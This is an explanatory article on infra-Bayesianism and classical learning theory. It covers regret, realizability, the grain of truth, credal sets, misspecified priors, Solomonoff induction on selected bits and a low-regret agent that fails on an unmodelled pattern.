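# Infra-Bayesianism as a response to weak spots in classical learning theory

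## What a Bayesian learning agent is promised, and on what condition

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs, learn and act in a world too complicated for it to describe fully. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing it in 2020. In ordinary Bayesian theory a hypothesis is one probability distribution, while in infra-Bayesianism it is, in the simplest case, a set of distributions. The agent judges a plan by how well it does under the least favourable distribution in the set. The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Its central object comes from imprecise probability, an older field that uses ranges of probability when exact numbers are not available.

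Infra-Bayesianism responds to a gap in what theorists can prove about ordinary Bayesian agents. They have proved strong guarantees for these agents, but the central ones assume that the true environment is among the agent's initial hypotheses. Kosoy argues that an agent smaller than its world cannot rely on this assumption.

### The agent and its hypotheses

On each turn, an agent picks one of finitely many actions and then receives one of finitely many observations from its environment. The record of actions and observations so far is the *history*. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the latest action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history.

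Each turn also brings a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent goes on forever, simply adding up the rewards gives infinity for good and bad policies alike, so theorists discount future rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total reward is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 describes a patient agent, which cares about turn 1,000 nearly as much as about turn 1. Much of the infra-Bayesian literature is written in terms of losses, which the agent wants to keep small; a loss of ℓ is equivalent to a reward of 1 − ℓ. Values from here on are rewards unless described as losses.

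The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it can consider, and a *prior*, which assigns each of them a probability. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

A slot machine has two levers. The agent knows that lever 2 pays out (reward 1) half of the time. Lever 1 pays out with probability 0.9 in the generous environment and 0.3 in the stingy one, and the prior gives each environment probability 0.5. The agent pulls lever 1 and wins. Multiplying each environment's prior probability by its probability of a win gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for generous and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for stingy, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. A second win on lever 1 raises the probability of the generous environment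 to 0.9. If the first pull had lost, the products would have been 0.05 and 0.35, and the probability of the generous environment would have dropped to 0.125.

### Regret, and what it takes to learn

The *regret* of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward of the best policy for that environment minus the expected total reward of the policy itself. This standard is demanding because the best policy is the one that someone who knew the environment from the start would choose. Always pulling lever 1 has a regret of 0 in the generous environment and 0.2 in the stingy one. Always pulling lever 2 has a regret of 0.4 in the generous environment and 0 in the stingy one.

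A better plan is to try lever 1 for twenty turns and then stay with whichever lever looks better. Those twenty turns carry about 18 percent of the total weight when γ is 0.99, and about 0.2 percent when γ is 0.9999. If the agent lengthens the trial slowly as γ approaches 1, the trial's share of the weight and the chance of choosing the wrong lever both approach zero, and so does the regret in both environments. A hypothesis class is *learnable* if some family of policies, one for each γ, makes the regret approach zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) explains that classes made of slot-machine environments are always learnable.

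Nobody has to design the trial period by hand. A *Bayes-optimal* policy is one that maximises expected total reward averaged over the prior, and such a policy experiments as far as the averaging makes experiments worth their cost. If the class is learnable and countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and if the prior gives every member some probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. The proof is short, and it exposes the condition on which everything else turns:

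- Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret tending to zero on every member. Its regret averaged over the prior therefore tends to zero too.
- Bayes-optimal policies have the smallest average regret that any policy can have, so theirs also tends to zero.
- Regret is never negative. An environment with prior probability *w* contributes *w* times its regret to the average, and that contribution cannot exceed the whole. Hence the regret in that environment is at most the average regret divided by *w*.

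If *w* is one in a thousand, the bound still becomes useful, though the agent may need to be very patient first. If *w* is zero, the last step divides by zero, so there is no bound. Matolcsi adds that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually computationally intractable, so most theorists prefer results that hold for every policy with low regret.

### When predictions merge with the truth

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a companion result about forecasts rather than rewards. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof. Let P be the agent's overall probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and let Q be the true one. Suppose every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability 1, the forecasts from P and Q, given the same past observations, converge as data accumulate. They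 converge in a strict sense, since the largest difference between the two probabilities of any future event shrinks to zero, even when events that depend on the whole infinite remainder of the sequence are included.

A prior with a *grain of truth*, which gives the true environment some probability *w* above zero, always satisfies the condition. P is then a weighted average in which Q has weight *w*, so P gives every event at least *w* times its true probability, and any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. The theorem needs few other assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it holds even when the future differs from the past, without the stationarity assumptions common in reinforcement learning. For an agent that acts, the theorem covers only the sequence that the agent's own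 policy brings about, so the agent's beliefs about what would have happened under another policy can stay wrong forever.

Without the condition, merging can fail completely, with the distance stuck at its maximum of 1 however long the agent watches. The agent may still predict well, though. In QuantEcon's running example, two observers watch a coin whose real chance of heads is 0.65. One starts out expecting heads about 11 percent of the time and the other about 89 percent. Both priors are spread smoothly over all possible biases, so they give probability zero to any exact value. The event "the long-run share of heads is 0.65" therefore has true probability 1 but probability 0 under both priors, and the theorem does not apply. Yet after 600 simulated flips, 64.3 percent of them heads, both observers put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 0.64. A *misspecified* prior, one that gives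 the true environment probability zero, removes the guarantee, and whether the agent still learns to predict well depends on the case.

### Why the truth is missing from the prior

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and has nonzero prior probability. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) objects that this makes the environment simpler than its observer, because a forecaster has to work with all its hypotheses and so always needs more computation than any one of them. The real world is more complex than the agent, since it contains the agent and perhaps other agents that are more complex still. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel, posting as Diffractor, and Kosoy, 2020) therefore treats the realizable setting as usually just a toy model. A Bayesian agent's hypotheses are all simple enough for it to compute,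 so it is certain, wrongly, that the world is too. Kosoy called this a dogmatic belief in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast, AXRP.

A second argument does not depend on size. Suppose an agent had an exact model of a world that contains the agent. It could run the model to predict its own next action. If its policy were to look up that prediction and do something else, the prediction would be wrong, so the model could not have been exact. The same problem arises when the environment contains somebody who simulates the agent, because an exact model of that environment would have to include the simulation, and with it the agent's own choice. Kosoy concludes that an agent facing a good enough predictor is always outside the realizable setting.

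Brittany Gelb restated these arguments in the opening part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), an introductory series, and a reader objected in the comments. The reader granted that no learner can simulate a process more complex than itself, but questioned why learning should need an exact simulation. If a learner only has to find out which of two functions is assigning number labels to graphs, telling them apart may be easy even if each function is very hard to compute. On this view, learning is hard because of the size and variety of the whole class of functions, regardless of how hard each one is to compute.

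Kosoy accepted the point but thought it mostly irrelevant. Outside contrived examples, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. People also build learning algorithms because they do not know most of what they want the agent to know, or cannot write it all in by hand, so the class has to be broad and mostly uninformative. Kosoy found it extremely implausible that anyone could in practice specify such a class that an agent could learn and that still included an exact description of the universe. This claim is weaker than the original argument, which read more like an impossibility proof, because it rests on a judgement about which hypothesis classes anyone could write down. It is probably enough, since a designer who wants a guarantee needs some positive reason to think that the truth is in the class.

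A more technical challenge to the argument from doing the opposite comes from work on a game-theoretic version of the same difficulty. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed this version in 1993 as the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a rich class of strategies that contains each player's best reply to beliefs spread over that same class. Several impossibility results followed, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution. It relies on a *reflective oracle*, an imagined device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and that may answer at random in borderline cases.

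Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to randomise in this borderline case, so there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, a Bayesian predictor can belong to its own hypothesis class, as *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes. Meulemans and colleagues use such oracles to define agents that model themselves as part of their universe without losing the grain of truth.

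The paradox therefore rules out only self-models that make a definite prediction the agent can read and then defy. The strategies that Wyeth and colleagues construct avoid it, but they are only *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but no one can tell at any stage how close they are. These strategies give an agent with a fixed amount of computation no exact hypothesis about its world, so the argument from size still holds for such an agent.

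Few guarantees are available when realizability fails. For plain prediction tasks, learning theory offers "agnostic" guarantees that an algorithm will eventually do about as well as its best hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is false. Kosoy's 2017 paper notes that these usually cover only short-term forecasts. For reinforcement learning, Appel and Kosoy found few comparable results. The best result they found for Bayesian prediction, by Cosma Shalizi, requires the true environment to be ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. Kosoy objected on AXRP that everything interesting in the real world happens before that point.

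### Traps

A grain of truth is not always enough either. Matolcsi shows why with a pair of environments, described here with rewards instead of his losses. The agent's first move is left or right. In one environment, left leads to Heaven, with reward 1 on every later turn, and right leads to Hell, with reward 0 on every later turn. In the other environment, the directions are swapped. The agent's hypothesis class contains both environments, and one of them is the true one.

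Let *p* be the probability that the agent's policy goes left first. Its regret is 1 − *p* in the first environment and *p* in the second. These add up to 1 whatever the discount factor, so every policy has a regret of at least a half in one of the environments, and the class is not learnable. A Bayes-optimal policy still exists. For example, an agent that gives the second environment a probability of 0.6 goes right. If it is actually in the first environment, it learns this at once but cannot use the knowledge to reduce its regret.

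A *trap* is an action whose bad consequences can never be undone. The slot machine had none, since a wasted pull has almost no effect on a patient agent's long-run reward. The real world has many (Matolcsi's example is death), and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how to act when there are traps. Infra-Bayesianism does not aim to provide one, and its positive results, like the classical ones, are about learnable classes. The Heaven-or-Hell problem carries over unchanged because an ordinary environment also counts as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

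### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism changes the notion of a hypothesis. An agent that cannot describe the whole world may still be able to describe some feature of it, such as "every second bit of this sequence is 0", without describing the rest. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities, as opposed to a probability held with low confidence.

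A *credal set* expresses it: a closed, convex set of probability distributions that serves as a single hypothesis. For a coin, a distribution is a number, the chance of heads, so a credal set is an interval. Kosoy's example on AXRP was the interval from 0.3 to 0.45. An agent with this hypothesis believes the chance of heads lies in that range but has no view on where.

The agent ranks options by their *worst-case value*, the smallest expected reward over the members of the set (or, with losses, the largest expected loss). A ticket that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.3. A ticket that pays 1 on tails has a worst-case value of 0.55, which comes from the other end of the interval. The agent would trade the heads ticket for a certain 0.35, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same interval would value it at 0.375 and keep it. If the agent holds half of each ticket, the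 bundle pays 0.5 however the coin lands, so its worst-case value is 0.5, although the worst-case values of the two halves add up to only 0.15 + 0.275 = 0.425. Unlike Bayesian values, worst-case values need not add up, because a different member of the set is the worst one for each ticket. This gives the agent a reason to hedge.

Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for an imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution in the set. The argument doesn't require Murphy to exist. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst-case value, and it is higher if the true distribution is more favorable than the worst one.

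Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't average over the set and carry on as a Bayesian. Kosoy answered that any average is again a single distribution, which makes definite predictions about the part of the world on which the agent had no view. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 0. An averaged hypothesis also predicts the other bits, and if those follow a pattern the agent can't compute, the agent makes wrong predictions with full Bayesian confidence. The credal set contains every distribution that respects the rule, so no behaviour of the other bits can count against it. An infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior, but it is over sets of distributions, and the hope is that the truth lies inside some of them.

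Requiring the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, does not change how the agent values its options. The expected reward under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of their expected rewards, so it is never below the smaller of the two. Adding mixtures to a set therefore leaves the minimum unchanged. If the agent knew that the chance of heads was either exactly 0.3 or exactly 0.45, it would value every bet on the flip just as it does with the whole interval. The set is also required to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, but this only ensures that some member attains the minimum.

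### How the theory came about

Kosoy's 2017 paper already used hypotheses of this kind, called incomplete models. Its main theorem is a counterpart to the merging of opinions. For any countable collection of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions, there is a forecasting method whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that the true distribution satisfies. In the proof, forecasts are prices in an imaginary betting market, set so that no gambler can make unlimited profits. Kosoy described the setting as lying between the realizable and the unrealizable, because the true distribution must satisfy some model but can otherwise be arbitrarily adversarial.

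That theorem was about prediction, and an agent also has to act. In 2020 Appel tried to write a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models and found that the mathematics did not quite work. Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and after five months of joint work the two published their sequence of posts in August. By Appel's account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the text and filled out the proof sketches. They developed much of the new machinery because they could find no satisfactory way to update a set of environments after an observation. Credal sets were not new. Kosoy has said that the idea came from a vague acquaintance with imprecise probability rather than from a study of it, and sees the connection to reinforcement learning as the main novelty. The work is part of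 a wider research programme on provable guarantees for AI systems, which Kosoy first described in 2018 and updated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

The 2020 posts are difficult, and a note since added to them recommends that newcomers start with Gelb's series instead. According to the note, the posts use obsolete notation and were not arranged for teaching, although some of their results appear nowhere else. Gelb's series uses only credal sets until its fifth and last part, which introduces more general objects when the agent faces opponents who can predict it.

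## Sequences that the prior leaves out

### Laplace's rule on two regular sequences

The problem is simplest for a forecaster that only watches, since nothing it does can change the sequence. Suppose it watches coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N flips with h heads, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) on the next flip, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. The estimate is 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after a single head, and if the coin does have a fixed bias, the estimate converges to it.

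Now suppose the flips strictly alternate, starting with heads. A coin with a fixed bias has no chance of alternating forever, so the prior gives this sequence probability zero. After an even number of flips, the estimate is exactly 1/2. After an odd number, it leans towards heads even though the next flip is tails, but the lean shrinks from 2/3 after one flip to 51/101 after 99. The forecaster never learns the alternation, but its estimate converges to 1/2, which is the fixed bias that best fits the sequence and favours neither outcome.

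Laplace's rule does worse on another regular sequence, which has 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every run, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop. After seven flips, for example, five have been heads, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are tails. At the end of a run of length 2^k, the number of flips so far is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k, which is just under 2 × 2^k. The outcome in that run also filled every second earlier run, so its count is 2^k + 2^(k−2) + 2^(k−4) + …, which is close to 4/3 × 2^k because each term is a quarter of the one before. That outcome therefore makes up about 2/3 of the flips.

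The estimate returns to 1/2 only after the next run makes up the difference, which takes a third of that run. The first twenty runs contain 1,048,575 flips. Someone who always bets on the outcome that Laplace's rule favours loses about 350,000 of these bets, while someone who bets that the last outcome will repeat loses 19.

The forecaster does not become more cautious as it sees more data. After twenty runs, its beliefs about the chance of heads cluster around 1/3, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. After one more run, they cluster even more tightly around 2/3.

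### How much the doubling runs prove

A slightly larger hypothesis class, the Markov chains, handles this case. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next outcome depends on the last one (or, in higher-order chains, on the last few). A forecaster with a uniform prior over first-order chains applies Laplace's rule separately to the flips that follow heads and the flips that follow tails, so it soon predicts that runs will continue.

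Log loss measures the improvement. A forecast that gave probability p to the actual outcome has a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, so the loss is one bit if p was 1/2 and zero if p was 1. Over the 1,048,575 flips, the Markov forecaster's total loss is about 360 bits, while Laplace's rule loses about 963,000, not much less than forecasting 1/2 every time.

The Markov prior also leaves out the true sequence, because a chain with any positive chance of switching would keep switching at a steady rate, and a chain with no chance would never switch. The Markov forecaster therefore makes a confident, wrong prediction each time a run ends, but that happens only 19 times in a million flips.

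The doubling runs show that a misspecified Bayesian's forecasts can stay poor and never settle, even on a sequence with a one-line description, while its posterior becomes ever more certain. They do not show that this sequence is hard for Bayesians in general, because a designer who knows the sequence can always add it to the prior.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) state in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a Bayesian cannot include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory, citing the philosopher Hilary Putnam among others. For any forecaster that a computer can run, consider the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the forecaster gives the lower probability. A program can generate this sequence by running the forecaster, so the sequence is computable, yet the forecaster never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. As in the argument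 from size, generating the sequence takes more computation than running the forecaster.

Bayes' rule cannot recover from such an omission because it multiplies the prior probability, so a prior of zero stays zero. One proposed repair, the "open-minded" Bayesianism of Silvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, lets the agent add hypotheses as people propose them. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that the original versions can fail to converge even after somebody has proposed the truth, because an endless stream of false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far, can keep drawing probability away from it. Their own version gives a new hypothesis no credit for fitting data that came before it, which restores the guarantee of convergence, but only if somebody proposes the truth.

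### What a posterior does when every hypothesis is false

The alternating coin and the doubling runs differ in a way that statisticians have studied since the 1960s. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data, which is 2 to the power of minus its total log loss, so small differences in average loss compound. On the alternating sequence, the average log loss is 1 bit per flip for a fair coin and 1.029 bits for a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. After a thousand flips, the weight of the second coin relative to the first has fallen by a factor of several hundred million.

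The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest average loss. The results below measure how close a hypothesis is to the true distribution by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the amount by which the hypothesis's expected loss exceeds that of the true distribution. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, the "asymptotic carrier". *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the minimisers of the divergence in much larger hypothesis classes. Both results are for independent draws from one fixed distribution.

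Berk also found that the posterior need not settle down within that set. Suppose, for example, that the coin is fair and the forecaster considers only two hypotheses, a 0.75 chance of heads and a 0.25 chance, which are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first, and each tail divides them by three. With equal priors, a lead of ten heads makes the odds 59,049 to 1. Over endless fair flips, heads and tails will each lead by more than ten infinitely often, so the forecaster will keep switching between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

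In the doubling runs, no fixed coin stays closest. The share of heads keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, and the best-fitting coin changes with it. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the convergence results to dependent observations, but one of its assumptions is that each hypothesis's average log-likelihood, relative to the truth, settles to a limit. In the doubling runs, this average settles only for the fair coin.

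Shalizi's example is a process that produces 1s in blocks of even length, separated by blocks of 0s of any length. No Markov chain of finite order matches it exactly, because in a long enough block of 1s, a fixed number of past observations is not enough to tell whether the count so far is odd or even. But chains of increasing order can approximate the process arbitrarily well, so a prior over all of them can do well. The theorems also require the prior to suit the process that generates the data, and Shalizi saw no way, at least with these techniques, to guarantee convergence by restricting the prior alone. That is awkward for a designer who has to choose the prior before knowing the process.

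### Solomonoff induction and the even bits

The most ambitious solution is to put every program in the prior. *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). To forecast the next bit after a string x, it compares the total weight of programs whose output begins with x1 to the total weight of those whose output begins with x0. If some computable probability distribution generates the sequence, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If a k-bit program outputs the sequence, the probabilities given to wrong bits add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. These forecasts are only limit-computable, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a running program will ever print another bit.

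Consider a sequence in which every even bit is 1, while the odd bits record which programs eventually halt. No computable distribution generates this sequence, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not apply, which leaves open whether the forecasts for the even bits will still approach 1. If fair coin flips set the odd bits, the theorem would apply, since a short program describes the whole distribution.

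Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, took up this kind of question, which experts had been unable to answer for six years. It arises in practice when a program learns to sort pictures into categories. The program sees an alternating sequence of pictures and labels, and there may be a short rule for the labels but no manageable description of where the pictures come from. The answer is not obvious. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, by Matolcsi, describes a case in which the odd bits encode a message in Morse code saying that a certain even bit will be an exception, followed by a new message of this kind whenever the last one turns out to be false.

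Suppose a computable rule forecasts some of the bits in a sequence and is always right when it does. Lattimore and colleagues proved that Solomonoff's probability for the right bit tends to 1 along those positions, whatever the other bits do. The proof bounds the weight of programs that match the sequence so far and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, one can stop each program as soon as it would break the rule. A program that matches the first n bits and then errs becomes one that prints exactly those n bits and stops. Along any infinite sequence, as n grows, such programs hold a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print at least the first n bits. The probability of the wrong bit therefore tends to 0.

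The theorem holds for the normalised version of the prior, a detail that rarely matters elsewhere. Some programs print nothing more after x, so the weights for x0 and x1 add up to less than the weight for x. Normalisation rescales the two forecasts to add up to 1. Without it, some probability stays on the sequence ending at x. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each even bit copies the one before it, and showed that the unnormalised probability of the right bit fails to converge to 1.

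The vanishing-share step relied on a theorem that its discoverers had communicated privately. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) wrote that they could find no public proof of it. They proved convergence differently, using a two-player game, and obtained the first convergence rates. The squared errors on the predicted bits have a finite sum, though the bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program. The sum of the errors themselves has no such bound, even for the rule that every even bit is 0, because badly chosen odd bits can make it reach the order of log N/(log log N)² over N bits. Solomonoff induction therefore learns the even bits, but without the fixed limit on total error that it has for a fully computable sequence.

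Lattimore and colleagues left open a noisy version of the problem, in which each even bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of everything else. The question is whether the forecasts for the even bits converge to 0.9 whatever the odd bits are. Matolcsi conjectured in 2023 that they do. In 2026 Kusum proved the corresponding statement for Solomonoff induction with reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that allow a predictor to belong to its own hypothesis class. Kusum notes that this does not settle the question for ordinary Solomonoff induction, so that case remains open.

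### A hypothesis about the even bits alone

Kosoy points out that a single distribution has to forecast the odd bits as well as the even ones. This matters because Bayes' rule weights a hypothesis by how well it predicts both. For example, a forecaster might give equal prior weight to two hypotheses. Under hypothesis A, even bits are always 1 and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin flip. In the actual sequence, all even bits are 1 and a quarter of the odd bits are 1. After twenty pairs of bits, the data have probability 0.9⁵ × 0.1¹⁵ under A and 0.5⁴⁰ under B, which is about 1,500 times larger. The forecaster now gives A almost no weight because it predicts the odd bits badly, even though it predicts the even bits perfectly.

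Adding a third hypothesis, C, can help. Under C, even bits are always 1 and odd bits are fair coin flips. Its log loss is one bit per pair, against two for B, so it beats B whatever the odd bits are. But C loses to a rival that gives 0 a probability of 0.75 on the odd bits and 1 a probability of only 0.9 on the even bits. The rival's log loss on this sequence is about 0.96 bits per pair, so the forecaster ends up giving 1 a probability of 0.9 on the even bits, when it should be 1. Solomonoff induction avoids this error because it also contains a version of the rival with the same odd-bit probabilities and the correct even-bit ones, which a small hypothesis class may lack.

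A credal set can describe the even bits without guessing the odd ones. Let E be the set of all probability distributions over infinite bit sequences that give probability 1 to "bit 2n is 1" for every n. A mixture of two such distributions also gives these events probability 1, so E is convex. Each condition concerns a single bit, so limits preserve it, and E is closed. A ticket that pays 1 if bit 10 is 1 has a worst-case value of 1. For bit 11, a ticket on 1 and a ticket on 0 both have a worst-case value of 0, because for each ticket E contains a distribution under which it is certain to lose. For the noisy rule, E would instead contain all distributions under which each even bit has a 0.9 chance of being 1, whatever the earlier bits were.

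Kosoy's 2017 theorem covers hypotheses of this kind. If E belongs to the forecaster's countable collection and the even bits are all 1, then for any fixed k, the forecast probability that the k-th even bit from now will be 1 tends to 1. This is weaker than the merging of opinions. The forecast for the next ten or thousand even bits becomes reliable, but the forecaster may never assign a high probability to the rule holding forever. The theorem still applies when an adversary chooses the odd bits after reading each forecast.

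The proof uses an imaginary betting market in which one gambler buys a ticket on "the next even bit is 1" whenever the price is below 0.95. If the rule is true, each purchase earns at least 0.05. Kosoy's prices keep every gambler's total profit bounded, so the price can be below 0.95 only finitely often. The same holds for any other threshold below 1. For a general credal set, the gambler bets on whatever separates the current forecast from the set. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it does not supply a practical algorithm because the prices come from a fixed-point theorem.

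Kusum obtained a convergence rate in the reflective setting for rules that confine the chance of the next bit to a computable interval. The argument compares the predictor with a corrected forecaster, which makes the same forecasts but moves any that lie outside the interval to its nearer end. With a reflective oracle, this corrected forecaster is one of the predictor's hypotheses and has some prior weight *w*. The predictor's total log loss can therefore exceed the corrected forecaster's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits plus a constant. But if the rule is true, each correction saves bits on average, so large corrections must become rare. If the description of the rule and the constant in Kusum's theorem total 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. Ordinary Solomonoff forecasts are computable only in the limit, so the corrected forecaster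 need not be among the ordinary predictor's hypotheses, and the argument does not carry over.

### Competing with the best predictor in a class

Classical learning theory addressed much of this long before infra-Bayesianism. For prediction, it dropped the realizability assumption and required only that the learner do nearly as well as its best hypothesis.

*Agnostic learning* deals with batches of data and doesn't assume realizability, which would mean that some rule in the class makes no errors. In the standard setting, as *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) describes it, one unknown distribution generates all the examples independently, and the learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on them. The learner's error rate still gets close to that of the best rule in the class. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, a standard calculation puts it within 0.05,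 with 95 percent confidence. *Credal Learning Theory* extends such bounds to the case where new data may come from a different distribution, provided that this distribution lies in a known credal set.

*Prediction with expert advice* does not even assume that a distribution exists. The learner combines forecasts from a fixed list of experts and shifts weight towards those that have done well. For log loss, Bayes' rule is already such a method. The Bayesian mixture of the experts' forecasts gives any sequence at least *w* times the probability that an expert with prior weight *w* gave it, so its total log loss exceeds that expert's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. With 1,000 equally weighted experts, this bound is about 10 bits, regardless of the sequence's length.

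Laplace's rule has a similar guarantee, which holds on the doubling runs. Its total log loss is never more than log₂(N + 1) bits above that of the best fixed-bias coin in hindsight, or 20 bits after twenty runs. But the best coin's own loss is about 963,000 bits. A guarantee of matching the best member of a class is only as good as that member's predictions, and here a forecaster whose class includes the Markov chains has a loss thousands of times smaller.

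Predicting the even bits has a classical solution too. A *sleeping expert* makes forecasts only on some turns, and its weight stays fixed on the others. Suppose one such expert gives probability 1 to every even bit being 1. If the learner gives a 1 probability p on an even turn and the 1 appears, the learner multiplies the expert's weight by 1/p. The experts' weights sum to 1, so this expert's weight can't exceed 1. If it started at 1/1,024, the learner's total log loss on the even bits is at most 10 bits, whatever the odd bits are.

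Kosoy acknowledged that this method covers the even-bits example if the task is to forecast only the next observation. Incomplete models are more general because they can also restrict what an observation may be. For example, they can require that each of three possible readings always has a probability of at least 0.1, as with a sensor that outputs a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time. They also support forecasts over longer horizons. For sequences that the forecaster cannot influence, this is a moderate gain over earlier methods.

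### When actions change the observations

Expert advice relies on scoring every expert against the same record. This works for forecasting because the learner's forecasts don't affect the bits, but an agent's record depends on its actions.

Suppose a light is red or green on each turn. The action "take" always pays 0.4. The action "invest" pays 1 when the light is green and 0 when it is red, and the light is green only if the agent invested on both of the previous two turns. An agent that always takes sees only red. Against that sequence of red lights, an expert that always invests would have earned 0 per turn, so the agent seems to have chosen perfectly. But if the agent had followed that expert, it would have earned 1 on every turn after the second. If the agent is patient, its regret is therefore close to 0.6. Investing on a single turn as an experiment would not have revealed the higher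 payoff.

The agent may have to follow a policy for a while to find out how good it is, and if the environment contains traps, the agent may not get a second try. Methods for adversarial bandits deal with a milder problem, in which the agent sees only the payoff of the action it chose. The batch theory also has difficulty here, because a new policy changes the distribution of the data. These problems help explain why Appel and Kosoy found agnostic results for prediction but few for reinforcement learning.

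A misspecified Bayesian agent faces a further difficulty when it acts, because the best-fitting hypothesis depends on the data, the data depend on the agent's actions, and the actions depend on which hypothesis fits best. Economists use such agents to model people with mistaken beliefs, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) notes that the agents' actions sometimes never converge.

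Even Solomonoff's prior offers less assurance here. Matolcsi considered an agent that uses it to maximise expected reward in a world where the agent's actions don't affect its observations. Even if none of the prior's hypotheses contained traps, Matolcsi was unsure whether the agent would learn to stop choosing an action that always yields less reward, because some hypotheses may predict a large future reward for choosing it.

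## A low-regret agent that fails on a regular pattern

An agent can have low regret in every environment it considers and still act badly in one it left out. The simplest example in Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* has two actions, X and Y, and two observations, 0 and 1. Playing X gives a loss of 0 and playing Y gives a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always play X.

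Its hypothesis class contains only *bandits*, environments like the slot machine, where each observation depends only on the action taken on that turn. Suppose the agent's policy is to play Y as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to play X forever after the first departure from that pattern.

In a bandit, the pattern soon breaks. Suppose playing Y produces a fair coin flip. The agent plays Y on the first turn, on the second with probability 1/2, on the third with probability 1/4, and so on, for an expected total of two Y moves. The regret is (1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2), which is about 0.02 when γ is 0.99 and 0.0002 when γ is 0.9999. The worst bandit, in which Y produces a 1 about 27 percent of the time, raises the expected number of Y moves only to about 2.15. The regret therefore tends to zero on every bandit as γ approaches 1, so this policy counts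 as having learned the whole class.

If the observations alternate, the same agent plays Y forever. It loses 1 every turn when it could have lost nothing, which is the largest regret possible in this problem.

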